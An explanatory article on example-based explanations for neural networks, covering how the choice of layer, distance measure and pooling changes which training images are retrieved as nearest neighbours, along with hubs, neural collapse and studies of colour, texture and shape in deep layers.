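# Choosing a Network Layer for Example Attributions: How Depth Changes the Training Examples Retrieved as Explanations

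## What is an example attribution, and where does the choice of layer enter?

An example attribution explains a machine-learning model's prediction by pointing to examples in its training data. If an image classifier labels a photograph "automobile", the attribution is a list of training photographs, each with a weight, that together support the label. For neural networks, the usual way to get this list is to find the training examples whose internal representations are closest to that of the new input. The closest examples depend on which layer's representations are compared, so the same prediction can have a different explanation at each layer.

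### Layers, embeddings and neighbours

A neural network computes its output in a series of steps called layers. An image classifier starts from a grid of pixel values. The first layer computes a set of numbers from the pixels, the next layer computes another set from those, and so on up to the output layer, which gives one score per category. The numbers in between are called activations. Each layer's computation depends on parameters, often millions of them, and training adjusts these until the scores tend to match the labels of the training examples.

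Much of the research on this subject uses convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, so 64 filters produce a stack of 64 grids. The next convolutional layer slides its own filters over that stack. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (2021) describes the standard design as usually having a fully connected layer between the convolutional layers and the output. In a fully connected layer, every incoming number contributes to every outgoing one.

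The activations that an input produces at one layer form a vector, called the input's embedding at that layer. Layers near the input are shallow and layers near the output are deep. The last hidden layer, which feeds the output layer, is the penultimate layer. Embeddings are more useful than pixels for comparing images, because a small shift, a distortion or a change of lighting can make two pictures of the same thing differ greatly pixel by pixel.

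Given a set of embeddings and a measure of distance, the k nearest neighbours of a new input are the k training examples whose embeddings are closest to its own. A simple classifier can give the input the most common label among these neighbours. This classifier is transparent in a way that a neural network is not, because the k examples are the whole reason for its answer.

### Weights that add up to a prediction

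Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, define an example attribution as a set of weights on the training examples such that multiplying each example's label by its weight and adding the results (the scalar product) gives the prediction. Feature attribution instead gives each part of the input, such as a pixel or word, a value, and these values add up to the prediction. Example attribution identifies training examples that support the prediction, which is more helpful than feature attribution when single features mean little to a reader.

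For some models, the weights follow directly from how the model computes its prediction. *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions* (Boström, 2023) derives them for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the training examples into groups called leaves, and a new case falls into one leaf per tree. The training examples in that leaf share the tree's vote equally, and each example's weight is its average share over all trees. Multiplying the weights by the labels requires numerical labels, so each label becomes a vector with a 1 for its own class and a 0 for every other. The product is exactly the forest's output, a probability for each class.

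An exact attribution can still list too many examples for anyone to read. On a dataset of 4,200 chemical compounds, a forest of 100 trees used about 54 training examples for each prediction of a numerical property and about 566 for each choice between two classes. Boström therefore changed the forest to predict from only the top-weighted examples.

An ordinary neural network has no leaves to read weights from. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) describes a network designed to have explicit weights, so that its prediction is a weighted combination of the training labels. For a network that is already trained, Dong and colleagues' method, EBE-DNN, puts a nearest-neighbour classifier on top of the network's embeddings and takes the attribution from that classifier.

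### The EBE-DNN algorithm

The procedure starts from a trained network, whose parameters no longer change, and its training set.

1. Choose a layer l, a number of neighbours k and a measure of distance.
2. Run every training example through the network as far as layer l and store its embedding.
3. Compute the embedding of the new input at the same layer.
4. Compare it with all the stored embeddings and keep the k training examples that are nearest by the chosen measure.
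5. Give each of these k examples the weight 1/k, and every other training example the weight 0.
6. Return the most common label among the k, together with the examples themselves.

Suppose k is 10, and the ten neighbours of a test photograph are eight automobiles and two trucks, each with weight 0.1. With the labels coded as vectors, the weighted sum is 0.8 for automobile, 0.2 for truck and 0 for every other class. The attribution adds up to these vote shares, but the algorithm returns only the class with the largest share, "automobile". It would return the same label if all ten neighbours were automobiles, or if four were automobiles, three were trucks and three were ships. The definition of example attribution therefore holds exactly for the vote shares, but only loosely for the label the user sees.

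The gap between either of these and the network's own output is wider, because the calculation uses nothing beyond layer l. The network might give "automobile" a probability of 0.99 where the neighbours give it 0.8, or it might choose "truck". In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) fit nearest-neighbour classifiers and other transparent models to the embeddings of language models, and they say that the resulting examples faithfully explain the transparent classifier, not the original network. The same is true of EBE-DNN, although Dong and colleagues sometimes write as if the examples directly showed how the network makes decisions.

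### The choices that come with a layer

Which examples are retrieved depends on both the layer and how their embeddings are compared. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared the three common measures. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two embeddings. The dot product multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their directions count.

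A toy case shows how much these can differ. The input's embedding is (1, 1), and three training examples have the embeddings A = (3, 3), B = (1, 0) and C = (10, 0).

| Training example | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 3) | 2.83 | 1.00 | 6 |
| B = (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1 |
| C = (10, 0) | 9.06 | 0.71 | 10 |

B is nearest by Euclidean distance, A by cosine similarity and C by dot product. C ranks first only because its vector is long, so it would also rank first for many other inputs. This is a practical problem. Hanawa and colleagues used the last hidden layer to measure how often the most similar training example had the label that the model predicted. The average was 0.89 for cosine similarity, 0.88 for Euclidean distance and 0.58 for dot product. Dong and colleagues chose cosine similarity because it suits high-dimensional vectors and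 because network operations such as convolution and normalisation can rescale activations.

Convolutional layers require another choice, because they output a stack of grids, which must be turned into a vector before distances can be computed. This can be done by flattening, which writes out every number in every grid, or by pooling, which replaces each grid with a summary such as its average. With 64 filters and grids of 8 by 8, flattening gives 4,096 numbers and average pooling gives 64. Flattening preserves position, so a car on the left of the picture and the same car on the right can have embeddings that are far apart. Average pooling largely removes that difference, along with all information about layout. In the pseudocode of EBE-DNN, this choice is part of a single function, Transform, but it can change which neighbours are retrieved, just as the choice of distance can. Text requires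 a similar step, because a language model has one vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Su and colleagues average these vectors to get one embedding per sentence.

A larger number of neighbours, k, makes the vote less dependent on any one example but the explanation harder to take in. Su and colleagues point out that if many neighbours vote and only the closest few are shown, the two groups can disagree. For example, if nine of fifteen neighbours are automobiles but three of the nearest five are trucks, a user who sees only those five gets an explanation that contradicts the prediction.

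Dong and colleagues treat the layer as another setting to tune. They ran EBE-DNN on each of the 20 convolutional layers of ResNet18, a widely used image network, and found that the choice of layer affected accuracy much more than k did. The retrieved images also changed with depth, from ones with matching colours at shallow layers to ones that shared little except their category at deep layers.

### How the penultimate layer became the default

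Example attribution is older than deep learning. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, trace it to 1999, when Rich Caruana and colleagues at UCLA had a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. To explain a prediction, they compared the patient's hidden-layer activations with those of every training patient and presented the closest cases by Euclidean distance. The 1999 paper had no detailed results and no trials with users. Networks of that type typically had a single hidden layer, so the choice of layer would hardly have come up.

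A South Korean group was working on a similar idea at about the same time, but without embeddings. They measured how much each input feature mattered to the network, for instance by setting the feature to zero and recording how much the prediction changed. They then searched for neighbours among the raw inputs, giving more weight to the important features. Later work on deep learning mostly cites Caruana's paper. By the time of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), explanation by example meant finding the k nearest neighbours in the activations of "the hidden layers", without specifying which layers.

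The usual choice is the penultimate layer. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, take a text's learned representation from that layer. *Datamodels* (2022) ranks training images by Euclidean distance in the same layer as a standard baseline, and Su and colleagues also take their embeddings from it. The choice makes sense because the output layer computes the prediction from this embedding, but few of these papers compare it with other options. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, compared several layers and chose the last. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering* (2020) instead combined layers with adjustable weights, on the grounds that low-level similarity may matter more to a person looking for anomalies in medical images and high-level similarity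 to one classifying scenes.

### Similarity, reproduction and cause

Neighbours get used to answer three different questions, and a layer that suits one of them need not suit the others.

The most modest question an example attribution can answer is which training examples the model represents as similar to the input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses training-data retrieval in its language model Steerling-8B to answer only this question, under the heading "Similarity not causation". The answer is correct as long as the embeddings being compared are ones the model computes with. This is true of the embeddings at every layer, so each layer gives a correct answer about a different stage of the computation.

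A stricter test is whether the neighbours reproduce the model's prediction. Yadav and Chaudhuri measure this by label agreement, the share of test inputs for which the nearest neighbour's label equals the network's prediction, right or wrong. One can rank layers by this measure, but high agreement does not show that the network used those examples to reach its prediction, because two procedures can give the same labels for different reasons.

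Many users probably want to know which training data caused the prediction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) frames this as a counterfactual question about what would happen to the prediction if one training example had been left out. The estimated change is that example's influence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show that this question is still incomplete until one specifies which behaviour to measure, what to change about the example, and how the model trains afterwards. They also identify the counterfactual that a similarity score measures. If the embeddings are held fixed and one small training step raises the model's score on a training example, whatever its label, the score on the new input rises in proportion to the dot product of the two embeddings. Deleting the example and retraining from scratch is a different intervention, and it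 can produce a different ranking even when both are computed without error.

Experiments suggest that neighbours influence a prediction more as a large group than individually. Pezeshkpour and colleagues warn in a footnote that similarity is not guaranteed to reflect influence, and they test whether it does by deleting neighbours and retraining a sentiment classifier. Removing the 500 nearest examples lowered the probability of the original prediction by 0.43 to 0.54 on average, depending on the distance measure, compared with 0.02 for 500 random examples. Removing the nearest 50 lowered it by only 0.03 to 0.07, compared with 0.03 for 50 random examples. Yadav and Chaudhuri removed between 1 and 20 neighbours and retrained image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the predicted label changed for 21% of test inputs when one neighbour was removed and for 19%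 when twenty were. This lack of increase looks more like randomness in retraining than an effect of the missing images, and they report no control run with nothing removed.

Image generators show the same gap. According to *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), when the training set is large, removing the source of a training image that closely resembles a generated one does not necessarily change the output much. The effect of removing an example and retraining is the same whichever layer one searches, so a layer's neighbours can only be a better or worse guess at that effect.

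## Why do an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer?

Each layer of a network enlarges some differences between inputs and shrinks others. An input's nearest neighbours can change as the relative sizes of these differences change. For example, a layer that shrinks colour differences moves two photographs that differ mainly in colour closer together, and they may become nearest neighbours.

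### An example with two features

Suppose an image has only two features, colour and shape, each a number from 0 to 1. The input has colour 1 and shape 1. Training example A has the same colour but a different shape (colour 1, shape 0). Training example B has a different colour but almost the same shape (colour 0, shape 0.9). A shallow layer multiplies colour by 1 and shape by 0.2, and a deep layer multiplies colour by 0.1 and shape by 1.

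| Layer | Weight on colour | Weight on shape | Distance to A | Distance to B | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | A |
| Deep | 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | B |

At the shallow layer, the difference in shape between the input and A shrinks from 1 to 0.2, which makes A the nearest. At the deep layer, the difference in colour between the input and B shrinks from 1 to 0.1, and their difference in shape is also 0.1, so the distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14.

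Both layers still contain both features. A classifier attached to the shallow layer could multiply shape by 5 to get the original value back, but a distance adds up the differences at whatever scale the layer gives them. The neighbours at a layer therefore depend on how large the differences in each feature are there, not only on which features the layer contains.

The swap is also sudden. If the weights move gradually from the shallow setting to the deep one, both distances change gradually too, but A stays nearest until the weight on shape slightly exceeds the weight on colour, at which point B replaces it.

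Real layers mix thousands of numbers instead of rescaling two, and most then apply a non-linear function. A common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. If an activation is −3 for one input and −1 for another, ReLU turns both into 0, and later layers cannot recover the difference unless another activation also encodes it.

### Why deeper layers favour categories

An input's nearest neighbours change partly because activations in deeper layers depend on more of the image. Most filters in common image networks cover 3 by 3 positions. On the raw image that is nine pixels, enough for an edge or a patch of colour. A second layer of such filters combines 3 by 3 results of the first, so each of its activations depends on a region of 5 by 5 pixels, called its receptive field. A third layer reaches 7 by 7. Receptive fields grow faster once the network halves the size of its grids, because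 a step on the smaller grid spans two steps on the larger one. An activation can respond to a whole wheel or face only if its receptive field is large enough to contain one. Pooling also contributes by removing differences in exact location.

Receptive fields and pooling limit which features a deep layer can respond to, and training determines which of those it uses. A classifier is trained only to tell the labels apart. A vehicle's colour barely helps distinguish an automobile from a truck, so the network can shrink differences in colour without classifying less accurately.

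*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) compares two classifiers with two models trained without class labels, DINOv2 and iGPT. In the early layers of all four models, an image's neighbours tended to match it in edges, colour or texture. This tendency weakened in the late layers of the classifiers but stayed strong in DINOv2 and iGPT. Depth alone therefore does not remove low-level detail. However, the models also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training goal. Mahaut and Baroni note that DINOv2's larger embeddings leave it more room to keep low-level detail alongside other information.

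In the 2025 thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, an image generator adds noise to a photograph and then removes it, producing a new image that resembles the original less as the amount of noise grows. At a certain amount of noise, the class abruptly changes, and the classifier's output scores for the two images stop matching. Around that point, the two images become more alike at the first layers than at later ones, apparently because the generator reuses small details of the original in an image of something else. The same pair of images can therefore be close together at a shallow layer and far apart at the output. The result held for the convolutional network ConvNeXt and for ResNets of several widths and depths.

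### Measuring how many neighbours stay the same

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, followed the neighbours of 90,000 photographs through ResNet152, a classifier with 152 layers. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with 300 images from each of 300 classes. For every image at every layer studied, they found the 30 nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. They then compared layers with a measure called neighbourhood overlap:

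χ(l, m) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(l) × Aᵢⱼ(m)

Here N is the number of images and k the number of neighbours. Aᵢⱼ(l) is 1 if image j is among the k nearest neighbours of image i at layer l, and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only if j is a neighbour of i at both layers, so the inner sum counts the neighbours the two layers share. An image that keeps 12 of its 30 neighbours contributes a fraction of 0.4, and the overlap is the average of these fractions over all images.

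The same formula can compare a layer with the class labels. The second A is then 1 for every pair of images in the same class, and the result is the average share of neighbours that belong to the input's own class. With 300 equal classes, random neighbours would score about 0.003.

This class overlap stayed close to zero for most of ResNet152's depth. It was only 0.10 at layer 142, then rose to 0.72 within about ten layers. The overlap with the output layer's neighbours was also close to zero up to layer 142, then reached 0.35 at layer 151 and 0.73 at layer 152, the last before the output. Moving back one layer from the output therefore replaces about a quarter of the neighbours, and moving back two replaces about two thirds.

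Neighbours also changed before layer 142. The first layer replaced about 80% of the neighbours found by comparing raw pixels. After that, each layer kept about 95% of the previous layer's neighbours, and it took 20 to 30 layers to replace half of them. Layer 142 alone replaced 45%.

A later, longer account, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025), found another large change at the final average pooling, which kept only 31% of the neighbours. Pooling has no trained parameters, so how one turns a convolutional layer's output into a vector can affect the neighbours more than moving many layers does.

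### Broad categories form before narrow ones

The images also form groups that change with depth. Doimo and colleagues looked for regions of densely packed embeddings separated by sparser regions. The table combines the groups they found with the class overlaps in Doimo's thesis.

| Layer of ResNet152 | Share of neighbours in the input's class | How the images group |
|---|---|---|
| Input | close to 0 | Mainly light images and dark images |
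| 34 | close to 0 | One group |
| 97 | close to 0 | Two large groups, one mostly animals and one mostly artefacts |
| 142 | 0.10 | The same two groups, with 97% of the images |
| 145 | 0.2 | Smaller groups, such as dogs, insects and four-wheeled vehicles |
| 148 | 0.5 | More small groups, some of them single classes such as piggy banks |
| 151 | 0.7 | Groups for single classes become common |
| Output | 0.83 | Roughly one group per class |

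The network first discards the division into light and dark, which does not help with the labels, and then builds divisions that do. At first, the two large groups match the division into animals and artefacts only roughly, scoring 0.22 on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). An explanation from layer 130 might therefore show an animal when the input is an animal, but it would rarely show the right species.

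Class information is present in the embeddings well before the neighbours reflect it, as with shape at the shallow layer in the two-feature example. Doimo trained simple linear classifiers on the embeddings at different depths, and their accuracy on the 300 classes rose almost steadily from layer to layer. Their accuracy at separating animals from artefacts levelled off around layer 124. A linear classifier can learn to give the useful differences more weight, while a nearest-neighbour search uses the differences as they are. A layer whose neighbours come from the wrong classes may therefore still contain information about the class.

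The rise in class overlap depends on both the network and the task. In the thesis, the overlap rose only near the output in ten convolutional networks from four families, and the rise tended to be later and steeper in deeper networks. It was more gradual in a vision transformer, an image model that isn't convolutional. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the overlap is already 0.78 among the raw pixels and reaches 1 by layer 34 of ResNet152. On CIFAR-10 it rises more smoothly than on ImageNet. The late jump therefore seems specific to hard tasks with many classes, and category-based neighbours should appear much earlier on easy tasks.

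The experiment provides limited evidence about explaining new predictions because Doimo and colleagues used training images as the inputs, and the network had already learned their labels. An average can also hide large differences between inputs. At layer 151, some images had almost no neighbours from their own class while others had almost nothing else, so the same layer can give a class-consistent explanation for one photograph and examples mostly from other classes for another.

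More recent work suggests that neighbours do not always change gradually in the middle of a network. Mahaut and Baroni took each image's single nearest neighbour at one layer and looked up its rank at another. They scaled the average rank so that 0 means the same neighbour and 1 means a random one. In most of their models, this score grew smoothly with the distance between layers. In ConvNeXt, it went from about 0.2 to 0.3 and back below 0.2 over three consecutive layers, each compared with a middle layer. A result at one layer of such a network is therefore a poor guide to the result at the next. With 10,000 images, a score of 0.2 means that the nearest neighbour at one layer has an average rank of about 1,000 at the other. A few very distant images can raise this average, but even layers that seem similar by this score may agree little on the first few examples.

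### Hubs: the same example for almost every input

At layer 34 of ResNet152, Doimo and colleagues found that one image was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 inputs (84%). If every image appeared equally often, each would be in 30 inputs' neighbour lists. The most frequent images were very simple, mostly dots or blobs on a nearly uniform background.

Such an image is called a hub. Hubs arise because distances between points become more alike when there are many dimensions. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. In 300 dimensions, none of the distances is below 20 and most are around 25. A point's nearest neighbour is therefore barely closer than the rest, and a little noise is likely to change which point it is.

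In many dimensions, a point slightly nearer the centre of the data has a small advantage as a neighbour of almost every input, whatever the input shows. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) explain this in *GICDM* with Pythagoras' theorem. The directions from the centre to two random points are nearly at right angles, so the squared distance between the points is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. In 300 dimensions, a typical point has a squared distance from the centre of about 300, so two typical points are about √(300 + 300) = 24.5 apart. A point with a squared distance of 250 is only about √(300 + 250) = 23.5 from a typical point.

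High-dimensional data produce hubs only when they are denser in some places than in others. Points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere produce no hubs, because none of them is more central than the others. Hubs get worse with the number of dimensions along which the data actually vary, which can be far smaller than the number of activations. In ResNet152, this number peaks around layer 34, where Doimo and colleagues found the extreme hub. The choice of layer therefore affects how severe the problem is.

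A hub is close to useless as an explanation. If a picture of a blob is retrieved for 84% of inputs, retrieving it for a particular photograph of a dog gives the user almost no information about that photograph. Other training examples are never retrieved for any input, which is harder to notice. Salvy and colleagues measured both problems in the embeddings of four widely used image networks, including the recent DINOv3, on four datasets. Between 10% and 31% of the images were in no other image's list of five nearest neighbours. The most frequent 1% appeared in these lists 4 to 17 times as often as the average image, compared with about twice as often when there are no hubs. Hubs this mild would not ruin every explanation, but a user who reads several would keep seeing the same examples.

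Choosing a different distance helps only in part. Scaling all embeddings to the same length gives the same ranking as cosine similarity, which Dong and colleagues chose for EBE-DNN. In Salvy and colleagues' comparison, this scaling lowered the average share of images that never appear from 20% to 12%. ICDM, an older method from image search, lowered it to almost zero. It repeatedly rescales the distances until every training example has the same average distance to its own nearest neighbours, which moves hubs further away from everything else. This gives each training example a fixed correction factor that multiplies its distance to a new input before ranking.

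Salvy and colleagues used these corrections to evaluate image generators and did not test them on explanations. Rescaling also alters the network's own distances, which weakens the claim that the neighbours are the examples the network represents as similar. Counting how often each training example is retrieved across a few hundred inputs is an easier first step that shows whether a layer needs correcting.

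### Neural collapse: when all examples of a class look alike

The deepest layers have a different problem. Developers often continue to train a classifier after it labels every training example correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens to the last hidden layer during this period, using three types of image network and seven datasets. They called the result neural collapse, and it has four parts:

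- The embeddings of each class converge on the class average.
- The class averages become equally long and equally far apart, with the largest angles that this allows. For ten classes, the cosine between any two, measured from the overall average, approaches −1/9.
- The weights that the output layer uses for each class line up with that class's average.
- The network's prediction becomes the class whose average is nearest to the input's embedding.

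The usual measure of the first part is tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where Σ_W describes how examples spread around their class averages, Σ_B describes how the class averages spread around the overall average, and C is the number of classes. The dagger marks a generalised inverse, which works like division. The measure approaches zero as the spread within classes becomes negligible compared with the spread between them.

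If collapse were complete, all 5,000 training images of automobiles in CIFAR-10 would have the same embedding. They would all be equally near to a new photograph of an automobile, so an algorithm would choose which ten to return arbitrarily, for example by their order in the file, and the explanation would convey only the label "automobile".

Real networks do not collapse completely. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that collapse is a matter of degree, which begins before the training error reaches zero and grows gradually afterwards. Even if every distance within a class became a thousand times smaller, the ranking of neighbours would stay the same. But that ranking is meaningful only if the small differences that remain still correspond to something in the images.

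In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it showed neural collapse. Within each merged class, the embeddings still formed two groups, one for each original class, and these groups were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data. The researchers then clustered the embeddings to recover ten labels without using the original ones, and trained a linear classifier on the recovered labels. It reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test, about as high as a network trained on all ten labels.

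This is good evidence that a collapsed layer can separate dogs from airplanes, but an explanation usually needs finer distinctions. Yang and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using its 20 official broad categories as labels. Crabs then merged with lobsters, and bicycles merged with motorcycles but stayed separate from buses and trains. Differences between breeds, poses or camera angles are mostly smaller than the differences between these classes, so they seem less likely to survive. The result also depended on the network, since ResNet and DenseNet preserved the groups within merged classes and VGG did not.

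*Topological Neural Collapse* (Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, 2026) gives more reason to doubt that fine detail survives. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto trained networks with six fully connected hidden layers on four image datasets. The usual measure of spread within classes fell by a factor of hundreds or more at the last hidden layer, for example from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10. Many units in that layer also output zero for every training image in some classes, so they cannot help to rank images within those classes, though they remained active for others. For an average class, 24% of the units did this on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100.

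Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also split each class at random into two halves and compared how the units' activations correlated in each half. On CIFAR-10, the two halves disagreed 61 times as much at the end of training as at the start. The remaining variation may therefore be closer to noise than to shared structure, but this is only weak evidence because the measure applies to groups of images and each run used a single split.

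Theory does not settle why neighbours change from layer to layer. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives equations that predict the degree of collapse at each layer of a network without non-linear functions. To get exact results, it assumes that the examples within a class are interchangeable, which removes the differences that would make one automobile a better explanation than another.

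### How early collapse begins

Moving back one layer from the penultimate layer will often not recover the detail lost to collapse. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023), Parker, Onal and colleagues found that in most of their networks and datasets, the spread within classes fell steadily through the shallower layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class averages kept growing to the end. Most of the tightening within classes had therefore happened well before the penultimate layer. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) similarly reports that once a network is deep enough for its task, almost every training example is closest to its own class's average in all of the deepest layers.

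This seems to contradict the ImageNet results, where classes came together only in the last ten layers or so. Task difficulty probably explains most of the difference. Parker and colleagues used small images with ten classes in four of their five datasets. On the fifth, CIFAR-100, the spread within classes did not fall clearly during training, and classifying by the nearest class average matched the network's predictions only in the final layers. A user may therefore have to go back many layers on an easy task, but only a few on a hard one, to find neighbours that differ in more than their label.

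Almost all of these measurements concern training images, but the input being explained is usually new. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a ResNet18 whose CIFAR-10 training embeddings collapse does not collapse in the same way on test images. A new photograph can therefore lie some distance from a tight cluster of training examples. Suppose it is 10 units from the centre of a cluster with a radius of 0.1. Every example in the cluster is then between 9.9 and 10.1 units away, and their order depends mainly on which ones lie on the side facing the input. The nearest and farthest examples differ by only about 2% in distance, yet a ranked list puts the nearest first as the best explanation and leaves out the farthest.

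## What do the retrieved examples have in common at each depth, and how can that be checked?

Dong and colleagues reported a trend from matching colours at shallow layers to little more than a shared category at deep ones, based on one photograph of a blue automobile. Larger studies support the trend but also find that colour, texture and background can still affect which neighbours appear at the deepest layers.

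### A blue automobile in ResNet18

For a CIFAR-10 test image of a blue automobile on a white background, Dong and colleagues retrieved the ten nearest training images by cosine similarity at different convolutional layers of ResNet18 and described what they saw.

| Layers | What the ten images share with the input |
|---|---|
| First three | Blue and white colours and smooth surfaces, with little consistent structure |
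| 7, 9 and 14 | The shape of the bonnet, the position of the headlights, visible tyres and often the colour |
| 18, 19 and 20 | Wheels and the general form of a land vehicle, though some look nothing like the input |

The paper describes layer 14 in the most detail. Most of the ten automobiles retrieved there show a similar front with symmetrical headlights, all show one or two tyres, and six are blue. At layer 15, though, several neighbours come from other classes and accuracy also drops, so the change from parts to categories is less smooth than it appears in the table.

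This demonstration uses a single image. Dong and colleagues also show a cat, but only at layer 14. They judged the similarities themselves and do not report hiding which layer each set of images came from. They describe CIFAR-10 as greyscale, presumably by mistake, since it consists of colour photographs.

The demonstration also has no control. Almost any ten photographs of automobiles show tyres, so finding tyres in all ten neighbours is weak evidence that layer 14 compares tyres. The six blue automobiles are hard to interpret without knowing how common blue is in the training set. If 10% of the training automobiles were blue, a random ten would include six or more blue ones only about once in 7,000 draws. If half were blue, it would happen more than a third of the time. Counting the same properties in randomly chosen automobiles would have shown which matches are more frequent than expected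 by chance.

### Colour fades with depth but does not disappear

In *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet*, Baloian, Murrugarra-Llerena and Saavedra (2021) measured colour and texture separately. They collected 100 clothing images for each of ten colours and another 100 for each of ten patterns, such as striped, leopard and paisley. They passed these through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and averaged each filter's output at the end of each of the network's five blocks. They then predicted the colour or pattern by a vote among the five nearest neighbours, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

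| Block of ResNet-50 | Correct colour | Correct pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shallowest) | 90.0% | 58.7% |
| 2 | 93.7% | 82.6% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| 4 | 88.6% | 93.9% |
| 5 (deepest) | 78.4% | 92.5% |

Colour matches are most reliable at block 2 and pattern matches at block 4, which fits the order that Dong and colleagues saw. But the deepest block still matches colour for almost four in five images, and it matches pattern nearly as well as block 4. All the images show clothing, so differences between categories are less likely to outweigh colour than they would be in CIFAR-10. The deep blocks would probably match colour less well in a search over automobiles, dogs and ships.

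The filters show a similar decline in colour selectivity. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017), an analysis of single units, found that 40% of the units in the first convolutional layer and 30% in the second responded selectively to colour. The share was still around 20% in deeper layers.

The two classifiers that Mahaut and Baroni studied lose low-level detail in their late layers, while DINOv2 and iGPT keep it. Mahaut and Baroni scored photographs for edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness. For each property they kept the 100 highest, 100 middle and 100 lowest images, which gave nine groups. They counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one group with it. Chance would give 15.2%. The early layers of all four models exceeded 48%, and iGPT reached 51% in its middle layers. Because the groups leave out most of the images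 between the extremes, the percentages would differ in an ordinary dataset.

Mahaut and Baroni also show the neighbours of a photo of a dog on grass. At the second-to-last layer, the neighbours in DINOv2 and both classifiers are all dogs, often of the same breed. The DINOv2 neighbours are also all outdoors, mostly on similar green grass, while the classifier ConvNeXt retrieves dogs on logs and wooden floorboards. A user who sees only the DINOv2 images cannot tell whether they were retrieved because of the dog or the grass.

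*Visual DNA* (2023) reports a comparable pattern in a vision transformer used to rank photographs by their similarity to a whole collection of street scenes. With units from the first layer, the best matches had similar colours but sometimes showed a different kind of place. The best matches from the last layer always showed the same kind of place, though not always in the same colours.

### Do deep layers match shapes or textures?

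In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave convolutional networks images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an airplane with the texture of clocks. The networks mostly classified the images by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. This texture bias suggests that two images could be close at a deep layer because they have similar textures, but the experiment tested only the networks' final answers.

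Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated what share of each layer's units encode shape and what share encode texture. They redrew each photograph in five artificial textures, which gave them pairs of images with the same shape but different textures, and pairs with the same texture but different objects. A unit encodes shape to the extent that its activations correlate across the same-shape pairs, and texture to the extent that they correlate across the same-texture pairs. They added up these correlations for each layer and converted the totals into shares.

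In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the share for shape rose from 12.5% at the first of five stages to 17.0% at the last, while the share for texture fell from 42.2% to 33.8%. At the last stage, texture still had about twice the share of shape. The method forces these two shares and a remainder to add up to 100%, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact numbers. A network trained on images with randomised textures had almost the same shares at the first three stages, but at the last stage its share for shape was larger than its share for texture (26.2% against 23.3%).

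*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a test of simple linear classifiers on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. At the last convolutional output of a ResNet-50, these classifiers identified the texture's class for 80.9% of the images and the shape's class for 66.2%, where guessing would give 6.25%. Accuracy on shape fell after the final average pooling. In the convolutional layers of AlexNet, an older network, accuracy was higher for shape (77.9%) than for texture (65.6%), so the balance between shape and texture depends on the architecture as well as on depth.

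Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the original mixed images were an unfair test. The added textures also carried colours and pieces of outline, and they filled the background as well as the object. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one property at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy a ResNet50 kept:

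- After smoothing that removed much of the texture, it kept 80%.
- After cutting each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, it kept 83%.
- After shuffling a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up small parts, it kept 28%.
- After removing colour, it kept 92%.

They conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of parts. With a newer training recipe, the same architecture kept 62% of its accuracy on the 6 by 6 grid, compared with 76% for people.

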